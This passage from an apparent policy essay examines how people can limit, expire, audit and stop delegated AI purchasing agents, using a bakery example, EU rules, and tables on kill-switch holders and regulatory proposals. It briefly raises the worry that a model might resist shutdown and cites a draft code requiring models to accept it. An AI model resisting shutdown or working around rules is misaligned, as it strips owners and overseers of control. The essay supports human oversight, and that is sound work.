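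He tested the system with scripted trading scenarios and a simulated broker. Authority shrank and recovered when it should have and stayed the same after irrelevant changes, and the checkpoint rejected outdated orders. The tests show that the program works as designed in one field. It probably wouldn't have caught the bakery's problem, because no test of the agent measured what the bakers thought of the flour. Evidence about an agent also tends to come from its provider, who loses money when the agent's authority shrinks.

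Restoring an agent's authority automatically can also be risky. The owner loses little if software cuts the agent's limit from €20,000 to €5,000 overnight for a poor reason, but she could lose €15,000 more than she expected to risk if it restores the higher limit on equally poor grounds. It would be safer to let software reduce authority automatically but require a person's approval to restore it. The same rule would help when a provider replaces the model behind an agent, since Shajari does not let authority carry over merely because the changed system has the same name.

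### Grants that run out

A simpler protection against inattention is an expiry date. Bucci and Lu say that delegated authority should last for a set time, for one task or until stated conditions arise. Short-lived access tokens already expire, but software renews them without asking anybody. Under this proposal, a person must renew the authority itself. If everyone at the bakery forgot about the agent, a 90-day grant would let it spend up to €60,000 before it stopped, and a 30-day grant up to €20,000.

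Banking has tried expiring permissions on a large scale. Under EU rules, customers who let another company's app read their bank accounts originally had to confirm their identity with the bank at least every 90 days. The companies complained that customers dropped out at each renewal, often without meaning to, and in 2023 the EU lengthened the interval to 180 days. Britain removed the bank's role and had customers reconfirm their consent in the app. These apps could only read accounts, so when a permission lapsed, the customer's budget went out of date. A lapse could do more harm if an agent places orders, because a bakery could run out of flour while its owner is on holiday. To prevent this, an expired grant could still let the agent repeat orders from existing suppliers for a week, at no more than the last price.

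The British version reduces renewal to a few taps, so it is open to the usual, well-founded complaint that people will click without thinking. AULA would not prevent this either, although its records may help in court. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their system records who approved an action and holds that person to it, whether or not she thought about it.

IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short, to train the people who answer them and to audit whether the oversight works. An audit could add a nonexistent supplier to the form every few renewals. If the owner renews that supplier's authority to receive payments, the test has shown, with little harm done, that her renewals are not an effective check. Renewals should also be infrequent enough that owners pay attention to them. Four a year, each with a page showing what the agent bought and how much it spent, would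 probably catch more problems than 52 requests to press "Continue".

### Exit plans and practice

To buy flour on Thursday, the owner would need fallback capacity, which none of the measures so far provides. Some industries already have to maintain it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must document these plans, test them sufficiently, review them periodically and identify alternatives in advance. A bank that handed such a function to an outside company's AI agent would normally have to plan for losing the agent.

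Other industries learned the value of practice from accidents and attacks. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors. When a cyberattack disabled computers at the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, staff kept some plants running by hand. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars, so manual operation is better seen as a way to limit losses than to prevent them.

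A bakery's plan could be the two-page summary that a new buyer would want, plus a list of the agent's logins. Somebody should then place a real order from it once a month. The usual objection is that a small firm cannot pay people to stand by for an emergency, which is fair, so here is what a modest version might cost:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four hours of practice a month, at €25 an hour | €100 |
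| The same over 20 months | €2,000 |
| Hiring and training a buyer and paying for the mistakes, if she leaves in month 20 without practice | €12,000 |
| The same, if practice halves it | €6,000 |

The practice costs €2,000 whether or not she leaves and saves €6,000 if she does, so it pays for itself if the chance that she will want to leave by then is more than one in three. It is worth more if the agent also breaks down sometimes. An owner who is sure she will keep the agent, and can live with a day's outage, could reasonably skip the practice and keep only the two pages.

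Small firms could also share an experienced buyer. Ten bakeries paying €300 a month each could employ one, who would step in whenever a bakery dropped its agent. If all ten used the same provider and it failed, the buyer would be stretched, but might get through the week by ordering the same plain flour for everyone. The more common obstacle may be an exclusivity clause in the provider's contract, which would make it a breach for a bakery to practise ordering by hand. A law that let customers place some orders by hand despite such a clause would cost the public nothing and providers very little, and it would help the bakeries more than Article 14 does.

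### Who may hold the off switch

Some companies that build AI models promise to make them stoppable. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

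A model that accepts shutdown would remove the worry that it might resist, but it would remove none of the bakery's six obstacles. Even an obedient model cannot stop a change that its framework makes without its input, as happened in Santos-Grueiro's tests.

In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for something that does not depend on the model's attitude. He argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop one mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). In a company that runs its own models, that person is presumably an employee. When a bakery rents an agent, several parties have a claim to the switch:

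| Holder | Why it should have the switch | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | She pays for what the agent does | A thief could impersonate her |
| The provider | It can shut the program down fastest | It could threaten to do so in a quarrel over fees |
| A bank or supplier | It can refuse the agent's next action | It could shut out agents that compare prices |
| A registry or government | It can reach every copy at once | It could stop lawful businesses, by mistake or for political reasons |

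A provider's power to cut off service has already caused trouble in ordinary software. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, from email and other services because the EU had just sanctioned it, although the sanctions did not bind Nayara in India. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about ten days. If Nayara had been buying crude oil through AI agents that relied on those services, the agents might have stopped too.

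With a central registry, one stolen key or one bad order could stop every registered agent in a country. AULA lists the decision of a "binding authority" among the events that can end an agent's authority, so a government could end it as well as a principal. Experience with web security certificates suggests that mass revocation can also fail through caution. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites, found a fault affecting about three million of them and announced that it would revoke them all within days. At the deadline, it left more than a million in place because revoking them would have broken websites whose owners had not replaced them.

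The standard defence is to require two independent people to authorise the most powerful commands. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance each year of stealing any one key, and each key holder is unreachable 5 percent of the time.

| | One key | Two keys, both required |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attacker can use the switch in a given year | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that nobody can use it when needed | 5% | 9.75% |

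Requiring a second key makes abuse a hundred times less likely, though the reduction is smaller if one fraudulent email could fool both holders. It also makes failure in an emergency almost twice as likely. That tradeoff is good for a switch that stops a million agents, but not for one that stops only the bakery's.

The power to stop agents should therefore depend on how much is being stopped. An owner should be able to stop her own agent immediately, without anyone else's approval. A bank or supplier should be able to refuse an action that concerns it, subject to something like certified delegation, so that a shop cannot turn agents away merely for being automated. A provider or public authority that suspects danger could pause an agent for a day or two, and the pause would then lapse unless a court or the owner extended it. Stopping all agents of a kind should require two institutions that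 do not answer to each other. Restarting should always require the owner's consent, because a thief or an overeager official can do less harm with the power to stop agents than with the power to restart them as well.

Some disputes would remain. A government that believes an agent is helping to attack a power station will not want to wait for a second institution, and may be right not to. But such cases are rare, and a legislature can write an emergency exception for them, with a short time limit and a duty to explain the decision afterwards.

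### Which obstacles each proposal would remove

The table compares these proposals, the Data Act's rules on switching suppliers and stopping smart contracts, and the barriers that reject late actions at the commit point. None of them fully removes the contractual penalty, and perhaps none should, since a provider that loses a promised contract has a fair claim to its lost profit. AULA best addresses missing notice and lingering permissions, but it is still only a proposal. The methods for maintaining fallback capacity, by contrast, are old and proven, and the bakery could start using them this week.

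| Proposal | Contract penalty | Third parties without notice | Lingering permissions | Actions past the commit point | Code nobody can stop | No fallback | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | No | Partly: staff can reverse outputs | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | Law, but applies from December 2027 |
| GDPR, Articles 7(3) and 22 | Partly, for consent | No | Partly, for personal data | Partly: people can contest decisions | No | Partly | In force since 2018 |
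| Data Act | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly: data export | In force, under revision |
| European Law Institute's contract terms | Possibly | Possibly | No | No | No | No | Model texts only |
| Singapore's framework | Partly | No | Partly | Partly: approval beforehand | Partly | Partly | Voluntary, with case studies |
| NIST's work on agent identity | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Concept paper |
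| AULA | No, and notice periods could make it worse | Yes, among members | Yes, among members | No | Partly: members refuse the agent | No | On paper, simulations running |
| Evidence-dependent authority | No | No | Partly | Partly: rejects queued actions | No | No | Simulated trading only |
| Barriers at the commit point | No | No | Partly | Partly: rejects late actions | No | No | Local prototypes |
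| Grants that expire | No | Partly, if others can see the date | Yes | No | Partly, if the code contains the date | No | In use for bank data |
| Exit plans and practice | No | No | Partly: a list of logins | No | No | Yes | Required in EU finance |
| Microsoft's draft code | No | No | No | No | No | No | Draft, not yet used in training |
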